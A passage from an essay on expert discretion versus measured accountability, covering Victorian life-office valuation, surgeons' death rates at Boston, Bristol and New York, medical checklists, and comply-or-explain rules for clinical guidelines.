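Some offices had done far worse than choose an optimistic rate. They had added up the future profits, expenses and agents' commission contained in premiums that customers had not yet paid, and presented the total as profit. The Board rejected these accounts, hesitantly accepted some doubtful ones, and apparently had no power to interfere with offices that had drawn on only part of their future profits. Some companies spent a shilling (a twentieth) of each pound that customers entrusted to them, while others spent the whole pound.

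Malcolm and Hamilton also estimated how much each kind of mistake would reduce an office's reserve. Using the wrong mortality table would reduce it by about a tenth, assuming too high an interest rate by almost a thirteenth, and taking too much of the premium for expenses and profits by a quarter. With the same business, a cautious office might therefore hold £1 million in reserve while a reckless one held £600,000 and shared out the other £400,000 as profit.

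The Spectator pointed out that high management costs, the most damaging of these faults, were also the easiest for ordinary people to check. Wilson had noticed the same problem in 1853, when 25 offices reported premiums of £462,032 and management costs of £375,300. Hendriks thought a respectable new office could hardly operate for less than £3,000 a year before agents' commission, but these 25 had spent an average of £15,000 each. The actuaries' argument for judgment applied well to mortality and interest, but it did not justify keeping expenses from the public.

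Some of the actuaries' objections to rules still looked sound in 1874. Malcolm and Hamilton trusted only two mortality tables, both based on insurance offices' records, and The Spectator's writer thought invented tables were never justifiable. Yet the same writer believed that one fund in India owed its "splendid success" to an invented table. The table had led the fund, by a kind of blunder, to keep a larger reserve than it needed, so a rule against such tables would have made it less safe.

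Besides requiring publicity, the 1870 act made new offices pay a deposit, and only six opened in the next thirteen years. Rawlings sees the way the act closed off the market as an effect of fierce divisions within the industry. If life insurance became safer, the shortage of risky newcomers may be part of the reason.

### Porter's thesis

Porter uses the actuaries to support a broader theory about why governments and professions rely on numbers. Wise, Morgan and colleagues summarise it in *Ted's Numbers* as the counterintuitive claim that modern states appeal to numbers because their bureaucracies are weak. Officials and experts can rely on their own judgment when people trust them. Otherwise, they retreat to fixed methods that seem to leave no room for personal opinion.

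In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) contrasts the actuaries with American accountants, who made much the same argument and lost. Leading accountants of the 1920s and 1930s called their work an art of interpretation and warned that standardised figures often mislead. Government regulators feared that investors would lose confidence without standard accounts, and the profession had to set up its own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything. In 1941 the accountant Walter Wilcox was still protesting that cost was "a very elusive concept".

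The two arguments were so similar that something other than their quality probably helped decide the results. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the Victorian actuaries as skilfully deflecting the government. Porter's theory also fits what happened after the Albert failed, when actuaries had to publish more numbers because people trusted the offices less.

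Porter's argument fits 1853 less well, since it suggests that a vulnerable profession would adopt rules, and the actuaries kept their discretion. The Institute of Actuaries was new, and the trade's reputation was so bad that Dickens had invented a fraudulent life office for the villain of *Martin Chuzzlewit*. Many politicians disliked interfering with trade, which may have protected the actuaries as much as their own standing did. *A Calculating Profession* (Alborn 1994) offers some support for Porter over a longer period. Actuaries allied themselves with men of science in the 1820s and later distanced themselves from some scientific values, as Porter might expect of a profession that was becoming more secure.

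Porter's theory also risks becoming circular. In the 1996 essay, he suggests defining an elite as the people "entitled to exercise discretion over matters of public interest", so elites keep their discretion by definition. To test the theory, a historian would have to measure a profession's strength in some other way. Porter mentions prestige and vulnerability to outside pressure, but by those measures the actuaries of 1853 don't look especially strong.

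Even if Porter is right about which professions keep their discretion, those professions may not deserve it. He thinks the American accountants had a point, since legal accounts can be thoroughly misleading, but they lost their discretion anyway. The British actuaries were right about valuation and kept their freedom, but badly run offices also kept their privacy for another seventeen years.

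## Surgeons' death rates in Boston, Bristol and New York

A Victorian life insurer could take decades to fail, but surgeons usually know within weeks whether a patient has survived. Counting deaths is a review of outcomes, so surgeons cannot refuse it by saying that their skill is hard to put into words. The surgeons at Bristol and in New York objected instead that outsiders would misread the numbers, and they were partly right.

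### Codman's end results

Ernest Amory Codman joined the surgical staff of Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston in 1895. He complained that the trustees of charitable hospitals had their accounts audited but took no inventory of what the money produced. His remedy, the "end result system", was to follow up every patient. Proto (2015) describes a five-by-eight-inch card for each patient, on which the surgeon would record the diagnosis and how the operation went. The hospital would later add whether the treatment had worked and, if not, why. According to Hektoen International (2024), Codman wanted the records to identify surgeons who needed remedial help and wanted other people to have access to them.

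In 1911 Codman founded a private 12-bed hospital and ran it on this system. Russell (2025) reports that it cared for 337 patients in just over five years, and that in 1918 Codman published their outcomes, including 123 adverse ones. That is more than one for every three patients. He also classified the errors by cause, including his own lack of technical skill or surgical knowledge.

Codman applied to become surgeon-in-chief at Massachusetts General, arguing that his results there over ten years had been better than those of other surgeons. *The End Results of Health Care* describes this as a calculated provocation, aimed at a system that promoted surgeons by seniority. The next year he chaired a meeting of the local medical society and unveiled a cartoon showing the residents of Back Bay, a wealthy part of Boston, as an ostrich with its head in the sand. His book angered doctors by discussing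 surgical mistakes openly. Neuhauser (1990), in *Ernest Amory Codman, M.D., and End Results of Medical Care*, writes that Codman's contemporaries scorned his efforts.

Nobody could check Codman's claim to have the best results. The hospital had not followed up other surgeons' patients in the same way, and he had no way to adjust for the possibility that theirs were sicker. Even the figures from his own hospital depended on him to report his results honestly. But seniority was worse evidence, since it shows only how long a surgeon has operated. The hospital could have settled the matter by adopting the system he proposed.

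### What Stephen Bolsin counted

In 1984 the British government made Bristol one of nine centres for heart surgery on babies under one year old. Surgeons did the open-heart operations at the Bristol Royal Infirmary (BRI), several hundred yards down a steep hill from the children's hospital where the heart specialists worked. A public inquiry under Ian Kennedy later investigated how the service had run from 1984 to 1995, and most of what follows comes from its 2001 *Final Report*.

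Stephen Bolsin arrived in Bristol as a consultant anaesthetist in September 1988. He soon noticed that operations there took longer than those he had seen at the Brompton Hospital in London, and that children spent longer on the heart-lung machine. In August 1990 he wrote to John Roylance, who was about to become chief executive, that Bristol's death rate for open-heart surgery on babies was "one of the highest in the country". The letter was mainly about the hospital's application to become a self-governing trust, and Roylance said he had read it that way. Bolsin recalled a meeting at which James Wisheart, the senior surgeon, rebuked him for taking information to "outsiders". Wisheart denied that the meeting took place, although another anaesthetist remembered his annoyance at the letter.

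In July 1992 Bolsin and a colleague, Andrew Black, began to tabulate the results of open-heart surgery on 233 children in 1991 and 1992. The death rates for three kinds of heart defect worried them. They had put four deaths in the wrong category, but the BRI Inquiry judged their figures broadly accurate. Bolsin showed the figures to a growing number of doctors and officials but not to the two surgeons, because he thought they might cut off his access to the records. Wisheart said he first heard of the figures in February 1995.

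This complicates the story of a lone counter whom the surgeons refused to hear, but they also had figures of their own. They kept logs, held meetings about deaths and sent returns to a national register. The death rates for open-heart surgery on babies under one, with the national figures that the inquiry set beside them, were:

| Period | Bristol | National figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–86 | 26.5% | 21.8% (1984) |
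| 1988 | 37.9% | 22% (1984–87) |
| 1989–90 annual report | 37.5% | 18.8% (1988) |
| 1990 | 12.8% | 15.8% (1990) |
| 1991 | 30% | 15.8% (1990) |

In January 1995 nine doctors met to discuss whether the other surgeon, Janardan Dhasmana, should operate on 18-month-old Joshua Loveday. They agreed to consider only clinical factors and found no clinical reason to cancel the operation. Bolsin dissented on other grounds. Joshua died on the operating table the next day, and the hospital brought in two outside doctors to review the service. In 1998 the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found both surgeons and Roylance guilty of serious professional misconduct.

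### Sicker patients, a learning curve and small numbers

Wisheart believed that Bristol's poor results came from an unusual number of difficult cases. This was reasonable to suspect, since a hospital that takes sicker babies will lose more of them. But Alan Bryan, another heart surgeon there, described a culture of attributing mediocre results to the severity of the cases instead of trying to do better. The inquiry's statisticians found that the mix of cases could not account for the difference. After the hospital appointed a specialist children's surgeon and moved the operations to the children's hospital, the death rate for babies fell below the national average. Care was improving everywhere, which may explain part of the fall, but the region's babies had presumably not become much healthier.

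Dhasmana spoke of the "inevitability" of a learning curve, meaning that results start badly and improve with experience. Anyone can check this by counting deaths over time, so it isn't really an objection to counting them. Results improved at other centres but not at Bristol.

Dhasmana's attempt to learn the arterial switch suggests that some of the missing skill was tacit. The operation corrects a defect in which the two main arteries leave the heart from the wrong sides. Dhasmana stopped doing it on newborns in September 1992, after five had died. He went to Birmingham to watch a surgeon with better results, and took home a video. In July 1993 he went back for more training, but he still felt that "something is probably a little different in neonates" and that he had not managed to transfer it. He then gave up the operation on newborns. Perhaps neither surgeon could say what the difference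 was, but Dhasmana could tell from the number of deaths that there was one.

The third explanation was that Bristol treated too few babies for its percentages to mean much. This was true of most single years. The clinicians knew this and combined several years, and by 1989 the combined figures showed consistently poor results. The inquiry's experts calculated that Bristol would have found statistically significant differences by comparing three years at a time with the national data. But those data arrived about 18 months late, and by then the surgeons had much better results for 1990, which they took as a sign that they were improving. A rough average of the rates for 1988, 1989–90 and 1990 is still about 29 per cent, far above the national rate.

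### Excess deaths and who was watching

The BRI Inquiry found that Bristol's death rate for these babies was roughly double the rate elsewhere in five of the seven years from 1988 to 1994. Between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more babies died at Bristol than would have died at a typical English centre with the same number of operations. These "excess deaths" are a statistical total, so nobody can identify which children would have lived.

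The inquiry also asked teams of doctors and nurses to read the notes of 80 children, a sample weighted towards those who were young, had open-heart surgery or died. The teams judged the care less than adequate in 30 per cent of cases, and in 9 per cent they thought this might have affected the outcome. They rarely traced the problem to one person, and more often found delays before surgery, muddled intensive care, or specialists on the wrong site. The death rate was a good reason to investigate, but it was not enough to identify what had gone wrong.

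One of the faults arose because officials judged the centre partly by how many babies under one it treated. A quarter of the excess deaths were among children operated on just before their first birthday. The inquiry concluded that the hospital had delayed these operations, then fitted them in before the birthday to keep its status as a national centre.

Nobody had the job of judging the quality of the surgery. The advisory group that oversaw the national centres thought the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons were doing it, and the Royal College thought the advisory group or the hospital was. Norman Halliday, the group's medical secretary, did not pursue a Welsh professor's complaint about Bristol because it came without evidence. When he later received Bristol's death rates, he did nothing with them because nobody had told him the rates showed a problem. The secretary of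 the heart surgeons' society once wrote to a hospital to confirm the low death rate it had reported, but never wrote to check a high one. In July 1994 Bolsin handed a Department of Health official an envelope of data in a taxi, and the official filed it unread.

The anaesthetist Christopher Monk recalled that Roylance told him the matter was clinical, so clinicians should resolve it. Roylance did not remember the conversation, but Monk's account fits his general policy of keeping managers out of the review of doctors' work. In practice, this clinical autonomy meant the surgeons could explain away a bad year to themselves without having to convince anyone else.

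The inquiry was careful about hindsight. It thought the clinicians could have seen by 1990 that they needed to stop and take stock, and that by 1992 there was clearly enough evidence to raise questions. It did not describe them as bad people, and noted that surgeons elsewhere would probably also have carried on in the hope of improving.

### How much chance can hide

The small-numbers objection deserves an answer because it applies to good surgeons as well as bad ones. Suppose two surgeons have similar patients, but one has a true death rate of 2 per cent and the other 4 per cent. In 100 operations each, the first should have about two deaths and the second about four, but both totals will vary by chance.

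If the true death rate is *p*, the chance of exactly *k* deaths in *n* operations is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* patients out of *n*. For the surgeon at 4 per cent, the chances of no deaths, one death and two deaths are about 1.7, 7.0 and 14.5 per cent, which add up to 23 per cent. So almost a quarter of the time, a surgeon with twice the death rate will have no more deaths than the better surgeon is expected to have.

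The opposite mistake is also common. A surgeon at 2 per cent has a 14 per cent chance of recording four deaths or more. If a state had 100 surgeons who were all equally good, about 14 of them would look twice as dangerous as they were. Combining several years makes both mistakes rarer:

| Operations | Chance that a surgeon at 4% looks like one at 2%, or better | Chance that a surgeon at 2% looks like one at 4%, or worse |
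|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 14% |
| 200 | 10% | 5% |
| 300 | 4% | 2% |
| 500 | 1% | 0.3% |

For surgeons who do 100 operations a year, three years of results therefore separate the two fairly well. But patients have to wait for those results, and a surgeon's skill may change in the meantime. The New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* came out in February 2018, when its oldest results were about five years old. A hospital that wants to protect patients should not wait for statistically conclusive results before asking questions. Marc de Leval, one of the outside doctors who reviewed Bristol, said that at his own hospital queries like Bolsin's would have started an open discussion.

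### How New York adjusts for risk

In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around blocked arteries. It added individual surgeons' results in 1992. It counts deaths within 30 days of the operation or before the patient leaves hospital, whichever period is longer.

A table of raw death rates would punish surgeons who accept the sickest patients. SCTS, the society of heart and chest surgeons in Britain and Ireland, makes this point to patients by explaining that an experienced surgeon may have worse raw results than a colleague with easier cases. New York's statisticians therefore use the records of patients across the state to estimate how age, other diseases and similar factors affect the risk of death. They apply these estimates to each of a surgeon's patients and add up the risks, which gives the number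 of deaths to expect if the surgeon were typical. The published rate is then:

risk-adjusted death rate = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × state average

If the state average is 2.5 per cent, a surgeon who lost six of 200 patients when the model predicted eight deaths gets an adjusted rate of 6 ÷ 8 × 2.5, or 1.9 per cent. That is lower than the 3.3 per cent for a surgeon who lost four of 200 when the model predicted three. In a real example from the hospital group Northwell, Lenox Hill Hospital had an adjusted rate of 0.58 per cent for replacing heart valves through a catheter, against 2.22 per cent for the state. About a quarter as many of its patients died as the model predicted.

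The risk adjustment covers only recorded conditions. Two patients may both have diabetes in their records, but the surgeon may be able to see that one is much more ill. A surgeon whose unspoken judgment detects risks that are not in the model can also use that judgment to avoid the riskier patients.

### Whether surgeons turned sick patients away

Death rates among New York's bypass patients fell after publication began, and early studies concluded that care had improved dramatically. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues suspected that the rates had fallen partly because surgeons were choosing healthier patients. In an earlier survey they cite, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said the reports had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59 per cent of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

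The economists needed patients whom surgeons could not select, so they studied elderly people who had gone to hospital with a heart attack, because ambulances bring in such patients whatever their chances. Using records of almost 1.8 million of them from 1987 to 1994, they compared the change over time in New York and Pennsylvania, which had also started publishing surgeons' death rates, with the change in other states. They measured how ill patients had been beforehand by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year.

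By that measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4 to 5 per cent less ill relative to those elsewhere, but heart-attack patients did not. More heart-attack patients had bypass surgery, but the increase was entirely among the healthier ones, who gained little from it. Among the sicker ones, who had been in hospital in the previous year, the share who returned with heart failure within a year rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4 per cent. Second heart attacks also became more common. One version of the analysis found more deaths among these sicker patients, but another did not.

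Dranove and colleagues also reproduced the reported improvement when they looked only at people who had bypass surgery, among whom deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. They attributed the fall to surgeons operating on healthier people, not to better treatment. A death rate that counts only the patients a surgeon accepts can therefore fall even when care has not improved.

The study's measure of illness, spending on past hospital care, is crude. The biggest drop in treatment for sicker patients was in angioplasty, which opens an artery with a balloon, although these reports did not cover it. The economists suggest that hospitals had become more cautious about every invasive treatment, which is plausible but hard to confirm. They also found that sicker patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which was probably a benefit, and cautioned that the long-run effects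 might be better than those of the first four years. *The Inverted Circuit*, an article on Canadian health governance, says that New York's referrals took nearly a decade to return to normal, as methods of measuring risk improved.

### Objections that improve a measure

Most of the surgeons' objections have a remedy. If some surgeons treat sicker patients, statisticians can adjust for risk. If one year is too short, they can combine three and publish the range within which the true rate probably lies. To discourage surgeons from refusing difficult cases, they can count everyone with the disease, including those who never have surgery. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness in this way, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that doctors there changed whom they treated. This is only weak support for the method, because the researchers had doubted that these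 reports would have much effect at all.

A surgeon who objects that the model ignores frailty is asking for a better model, but no improvement would satisfy one who says that only the surgeon can ever know how ill a patient was. That claim makes every bad result impossible to judge. Even so, it can be tested fairly, and a surgeon with real insight into risk should welcome the test. The surgeon can write down an estimate of the risk before each operation, without giving reasons, and somebody else can later compare the estimates with the deaths.

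At Bristol, the clinicians took good results as a sign of progress and bad ones as a sign of difficult patients. Each explanation was believable at the time, but together they meant no result could have persuaded the surgeons to stop. The clinicians also distrusted the hospital's administrative records, because clerks had compiled them, and relied on their own logs. The inquiry's experts later found the records a good source of information.

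### Publishing by surgeon or by hospital

In 2026, some places still publish results for named surgeons, but this is not the general rule. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review, lists New York, Pennsylvania and the United Kingdom among the places that do. The American Society of Thoracic Surgeons instead gives star ratings to hospitals or surgical programmes. In Britain, Kendall, Trivedi and colleagues, officers of the heart surgeons' society, promised that one of its data programmes would publish results only by unit, in a form unsuited to league tables.

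The case for naming surgeons has weakened in one respect, because the people best placed to use their results often ignore them. *The Inverted Circuit* reports that twenty years after New York began publishing surgeons' report cards, cardiologists there made little use of them when deciding where to send patients. Results by hospital also cover more operations and reflect the work of the whole team, where most of the problems at Bristol lay.

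But a hospital's average can hide large differences between its surgeons. In the confidential first draft of their 1995 review, the outside doctors at Bristol placed Wisheart among the higher-risk surgeons and said that Dhasmana compared favourably with the best in the country. From April 1997 the British society collected results for each surgeon. Surgeons then had to answer to someone outside their own hospital, the society's president, who was also a surgeon. The president would question anyone whose results fell outside set limits and, if still concerned, contact the hospital and offer an external review.

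## Checklists in intensive care and the operating theatre

A checklist reviews the process of care while somebody can still correct a mistake, whereas a surgeon's death rates show how patients fared only when it is too late to help them. The doctor has to complete a few fixed steps, and a nurse often has the right to stop a doctor who skips one. Hospitals that tried checklists in intensive care and surgery reported improvements ranging from very large to barely detectable.

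### Five steps and the right to interrupt

The best-known medical checklist is for central venous catheters, tubes that doctors run into a large vein near the heart. Bacteria can travel along them into the blood. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) cites an estimate of up to 28,000 deaths a year from these infections in American intensive care units. The checklist's five steps are to wash one's hands, use full sterile clothing and drapes, clean the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid the vein in the groin if possible, and remove any catheter the patient no longer needs.

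The list doesn't cover which patients need a catheter or how to guide a needle into a vein by feel. The words "if possible" leave doctors some choice about where to put the catheter, and the right to interrupt did not apply in emergencies. In Jamous and Peloille's terms, the list moves a small part of the job from indeterminacy to technicality. A doctor could accept everything Polanyi wrote about tacit knowledge and still have no objection to the list.

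Peter Pronovost, an intensive care doctor at Johns Hopkins, asked the nurses in his unit to watch for a month as doctors put in catheters. The doctors skipped at least one step with more than a third of patients, though most presumably knew the steps already. The hospital then gave the nurses authority to stop doctors who skipped a step.

Doctors still resisted checklists. *Clinical review* (2009) lists staff resistance among the reasons checklists spread slowly in medicine. According to Nichols, in *Reality Check for Checklists*, doctors learn to be analytical and decisive, and many believe that checklists undermine their expertise and slow their decisions. That may be a fair complaint about a long list in an emergency, but it is a weak one about hand-washing. A nurse can see that a doctor hasn't washed without sharing the doctor's tacit knowledge, and a doctor who is corrected loses only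 the privilege of not being interrupted by someone of lower rank.

### Infections in Michigan

In October 2003, Pronovost and colleagues invited every Michigan hospital with an adult intensive care unit to join a safety project called Keystone. The 103 units that supplied data had 85 per cent of the state's intensive care beds. Each unit put a doctor and a nurse in charge, and the researchers coached them in fortnightly conference calls. The units set up carts with the necessary supplies, and staff stopped colleagues who skipped a step. The teams received regular reports of their infection rates.

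The researchers measured infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). The median unit's rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months and stayed there for the rest of the 18-month follow-up. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4. After allowing for differences between hospitals, Pronovost and colleagues estimated that the rate had fallen by 66 per cent, with a margin of error from 50 to 77 per cent.

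Most units were small enough to have no infections in a quarter by chance, so a median of zero does not mean that infections had disappeared. The median unit with baseline figures recorded 511 catheter-days in three months. At 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, the expected number is 511 × 2.7 ÷ 1,000, or about 1.4. If infections occur independently, the chance of having none is e^−1.4, or about 25 per cent. After a fall of 66 per cent, the expected number is 0.47, and the chance of having none rises to e^−0.47, or about 63 per cent. More than half of such units would then report zero in any given quarter, even though each still had some risk.

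The 66 per cent estimate is impressive, and people outside the intensive care teams counted the infections. But the project had no randomised control group, because every team wanted to take part and to choose when it started. Forty units started immediately and so had no baseline figures. The researchers had good evidence about infection rates, but they lacked the money to watch doctors insert catheters, so they could not say how often the five steps were followed.

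Later studies with comparison groups suggest that at least part of the effect was real. *Explaining Matching Michigan* describes one that compared 95 Keystone hospitals with 364 others in the region. Deaths in hospital fell in the Keystone group, although deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. In another study, researchers randomly assigned hospitals outside Michigan to the programme, and infections fell faster than the existing downward trend. AHRQ PSNet, an American government website on patient safety, reports that Michigan's infection rates were still low 18 months after the project.

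The evidence that the programme itself reduced infections was weaker in England. Bion and colleagues (2013) evaluated an English version called Matching Michigan and found that infections were also falling in units that had not yet joined. They thought the improvement was probably part of a wider trend.

### Eight hospitals and one province

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is longer, with 19 items, and the team goes through it aloud. Before the anaesthetic, the staff confirm who the patient is and what operation is planned. Before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the surgeon describes any difficult steps. Before the patient leaves, a nurse confirms that the team has counted the needles, sponges and instruments.

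Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to rural Tanzania (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share who died in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share with any major complication fell from 11 to 7 per cent.

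The researchers also recorded six safety steps, such as checking the patient's airway and giving antibiotics in the hour before the first cut. The results for each hospital do not show a simple relation between following the steps and avoiding complications:

| Hospital | Antibiotics on time, before and after | All six steps, before and after | Major complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
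| 1 | 98.1% → 96.9% | 94.1% → 94.2% | 11.6% → 7.0% |
| 2 | 56.9% → 76.9% | 3.6% → 55.3% | 7.8% → 6.3% |
| 3 | 83.8% → 87.7% | 30.8% → 51.0% | 13.5% → 9.7% |
| 4 | 80.0% → 81.8% | 67.1% → 63.7% | 7.5% → 5.5% |
| 5 | 29.8% → 96.2% | 0% → 0% | 21.4% → 5.5% |
| 6 | 25.4% → 50.6% | 1.4% → 18.1% | 10.1% → 9.7% |
| 7 | 42.5% → 91.7% | 46.7% → 92.1% | 12.4% → 8.0% |
| 8 | 18.2% → 77.6% | 0% → 51.7% | 6.1% → 3.6% |

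The improvement at Hospital 5 is the easiest to explain. Its staff began giving nearly every patient antibiotics on time, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. The improvement at Hospital 1 is harder to explain, because its staff already followed the six steps almost every time and complications still fell by two-fifths. Perhaps the introductions and briefings helped, or the staff took more care because they knew about the study. Chance could also account for some of the differences between hospitals.

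Staff at seven of the hospitals answered an anonymous survey. Of the 257 who replied after the checklist came in, 78.6 per cent agreed it helped to prevent errors. If they were having an operation themselves, 93.4 per cent would want it used, and only four people said they would not. So at least one in seven wanted it for their own surgery without agreeing that it helped to prevent errors. The hospitals had volunteered for the study and nobody knows how many staff ignored the survey, so surgeons elsewhere may be less keen. Even so, very few of these clinicians thought a surgeon's skill would make the checklist unnecessary in their own operation.

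Ontario provided a larger test when the province pressed all its hospitals to adopt a surgical checklist and made them report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before adoption with a similar number in the three months after. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the complication rate hardly changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

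The two studies' findings on deaths are closer than their headline figures suggest. Haynes and colleagues found the clearest fall in the poorer countries, where the death rate fell from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent. In the four richer hospitals it fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, a change that, like the one in Ontario, was not statistically significant. The Ontario figures are compatible with effects ranging from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of dying to a very slight rise. They don't show that the checklist was useless, but they make it very unlikely that it cut deaths there by almost half.

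The two studies' findings on complications are harder to reconcile, because the complication rate fell from 10.3 to 7.1 per cent even in the richer hospitals of the international study. In that study, trained people followed each patient, while Urbach and colleagues used administrative records. Those records probably left out many complications, but that would explain the difference only if they also failed to show a large improvement.

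### The list, the launch and the change in authority

Box-ticking is one obvious explanation for the Ontario results. A hospital can report a checklist as completed even if a nurse ticked the boxes while the surgeon was scrubbing. The checklists on an Airbus A319 have no tick boxes and need no signature, and the crew can check each item immediately. A form that must be filed afterwards helps an auditor, but staff can complete it without talking to one another.

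The way hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered too. In the international study, each hospital had a local leader and management support. The researchers told staff where their care fell short, trained them and visited every site. In Michigan, according to *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement*, each team also included a senior manager. A whole province is bound to include hospitals where nobody with influence wants the checklist. This explanation is plausible, but it can become an excuse if supporters credit every success to the checklist and blame every failure on how it was introduced.

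Improvement already under way could inflate any of the before-and-after results. Haynes and colleagues therefore kept their study to less than a year, and they found no comparable improvement in an American surgical database. The English experience with catheters shows why this precaution was sensible.

Nichols reports that the sociologist of medicine Charles Bosk, writing about Michigan in The Lancet in 2009 with Mary Dixon-Woods, Christine Goeschel and Pronovost himself, objected to news stories that credited a simple checklist. They thought the harder task was to persuade people with a long history of resisting checklists that the steps mattered, and to create teams whose members would question one another. They wrote that a checklist alone could achieve "not much". Pronovost had told American Medical News in 2007 that greater attention to infections, rather than the particular steps,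 might have produced the result.

This is a notable concession from the project's leader, but the evidence does not show how much the change in authority contributed. Michigan's units adopted the five steps, the right to interrupt, the supply carts, the infection reports and a wider programme on safety culture together, and Pronovost and colleagues did not test the parts separately. Some of the benefit may have come from better supplies. Only 19 per cent of the hospitals had chlorhexidine in their catheter kits at the start, and six weeks after the researchers wrote to their chief executives, 64 per cent stocked it in the carts. To isolate the effect of the change in authority, researchers would have to give every unit the same list and supplies, then choose at random which nurses could stop a doctor.

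A checklist and the authority to enforce it seem to depend on each other. Pronovost told Penn Today (*Hospital Checklists Need a Reality Check, According to Penn Collaborative Study*) that checklists work partly by making minimum expectations clear. A nurse who interrupts a surgeon is much safer citing a written rule than offering only an opinion. But the rule doesn't help much if the hospital will take the surgeon's side.

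### Rank and compliance

*Factors contributing to healthcare professionals' adaptive capacity with hospital standardization* (Tsandila-Kalakou, Wiig and Aase, 2023) reviews 57 studies of why hospital staff follow or depart from standard procedures. Doctors complied less than other professions did with hand hygiene, the surgical checklist and precautions against resistant bacteria, partly because they often defined their role in terms of authority. In one study, nurses believed doctors washed their hands less often, while the doctors saw themselves as leaders and role models in hand-washing.

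Nurses must count the surgical instruments and sponges so that nobody leaves one inside the patient. In some of the studies, nurses felt unable to insist on the count because of the surgeon's power. Surgeons and anaesthetists were also reluctant to volunteer information during the safety checklist.

Rank is only part of the explanation. Nurses also relied on experience to decide when to enforce the count strictly, and some skipped it when a patient's life was in immediate danger. Experienced intensive care nurses were more confident than junior ones about adapting protocols. Staff gave patients' needs as their main reason for departing from procedures. But many of the studies relied on interviews, and people who skip a step for convenience may well prefer to say they did it for the patient. Tsandila-Kalakou and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies.

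Stricter enforcement may not solve the problem. One study in the review found that monitoring and threats of punishment had no effect on doctors' compliance. In another, reminders from colleagues seemed to help, which fits Bosk's view that safety depends on people being willing to question each other.

### When doctors depart from guidelines

A clinical guideline covers more of a doctor's judgment than a checklist does, because it recommends which treatment to give. *How are evidence and knowledge used in orthopaedic decision-making* (Grove, Clarke and Currie, 2018) is a study of how three English hospital trusts used national guidance on hip implants from NICE, the body that writes guidelines for the health service. The researchers interviewed 64 people and identified 17 sources of knowledge that influenced decisions. One was the "innate feel" of surgery, since surgeons sometimes cannot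 know what they will have to do until they see and touch the joint.

That is a good reason to let surgeons change their plans during an operation, but a weaker one for ignoring guidance on implants, because surgeons usually choose the implant beforehand and other people can count how often each type fails. A consultant who called NICE "irrelevant" worked at a centre that specialised in replacing failed implants. The guidance did not cover those operations, so the remark may have been fair about them. It would not excuse ignoring the guidance on routine hip replacements, which surgeons there described as boring.

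None of the three trusts could show conclusively that its surgeons were using the guidance and that anyone was monitoring them. An administrator at one sent staff a yes-or-no questionnaire, and they did not always reply. Even if they had all replied, the trust could not have told a surgeon who had a good reason to use another implant from one who had never read the guidance.

In the newest study, *General practitioners and management control through guidelines* (2026), Lundegård, Grauman and colleagues interviewed 11 experienced Swedish family doctors. All valued their freedom to depart from guidelines, but several were also glad to have the guidelines. One said that doctors are blind to their own shortcomings and that guidelines act as a safety net.

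The doctors had ordinary reasons for not following guidelines, and most of these reasons would fit in one sentence of a patient's notes. One doctor no longer pressed patients to take cholesterol-lowering drugs if they didn't want them. Another sometimes ordered an X-ray that was not strictly necessary, because a patient afraid to move after an accident might need reassurance before starting rehabilitation. Some distrusted the people who wrote local guidelines. The interviewees also described intuition, but in one example, a sense that "something feels off" led the doctor to keep looking for a cause.

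One doctor said there was no time to give every patient with asthma and diabetes the recommended yearly check-ups, so deciding that less was enough became a matter of "professional judgement", even if the clinic looked bad in the national quality registry. This may have been a sensible decision, but the underlying problem was understaffing. If the doctor records only that the check-up did not happen, a manager cannot tell whether the clinic needs more doctors, the patient refused or the doctor thinks the guideline is wrong. The doctors explained their choices to an interviewer, but Lundegård and colleagues do not mention a written reason for any of these departures from the guidelines.

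### Comply or explain

Since the Cadbury committee's 1992 report on corporate governance, companies listed in London have had to follow a code of good practice or tell their shareholders why they have not. A hospital could treat its guidelines the same way. Doctors could depart from a guideline without permission, but they would have to record the departure and the reason at the time, and somebody outside the team would read a sample of the entries.

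Parts of the WHO checklist already work like this. Before the operation, the team confirms that somebody has marked the site or that marking does not apply, and that the patient has had antibiotics or does not need them. The surgeon still makes the decision, but has to make it in front of people who can ask about it.

Comply or explain is a compromise between enforcing the rule in every case and trusting the expert entirely, much like the 1870 act that let British actuaries choose their own interest rates as long as they published them. The reasons experts give for departing from the rule also help to improve it. If forty doctors record that a recommended test distresses frail patients, the guideline's writers learn about a problem they could not have identified from a compliance rate.

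A doctor's hunch is worth writing down even if the only reason the doctor can give is "something feels wrong", because a colleague can later check how many of the patients with such notes were seriously ill. A colleague could likewise compare a surgeon's estimates of risk with how many patients died.

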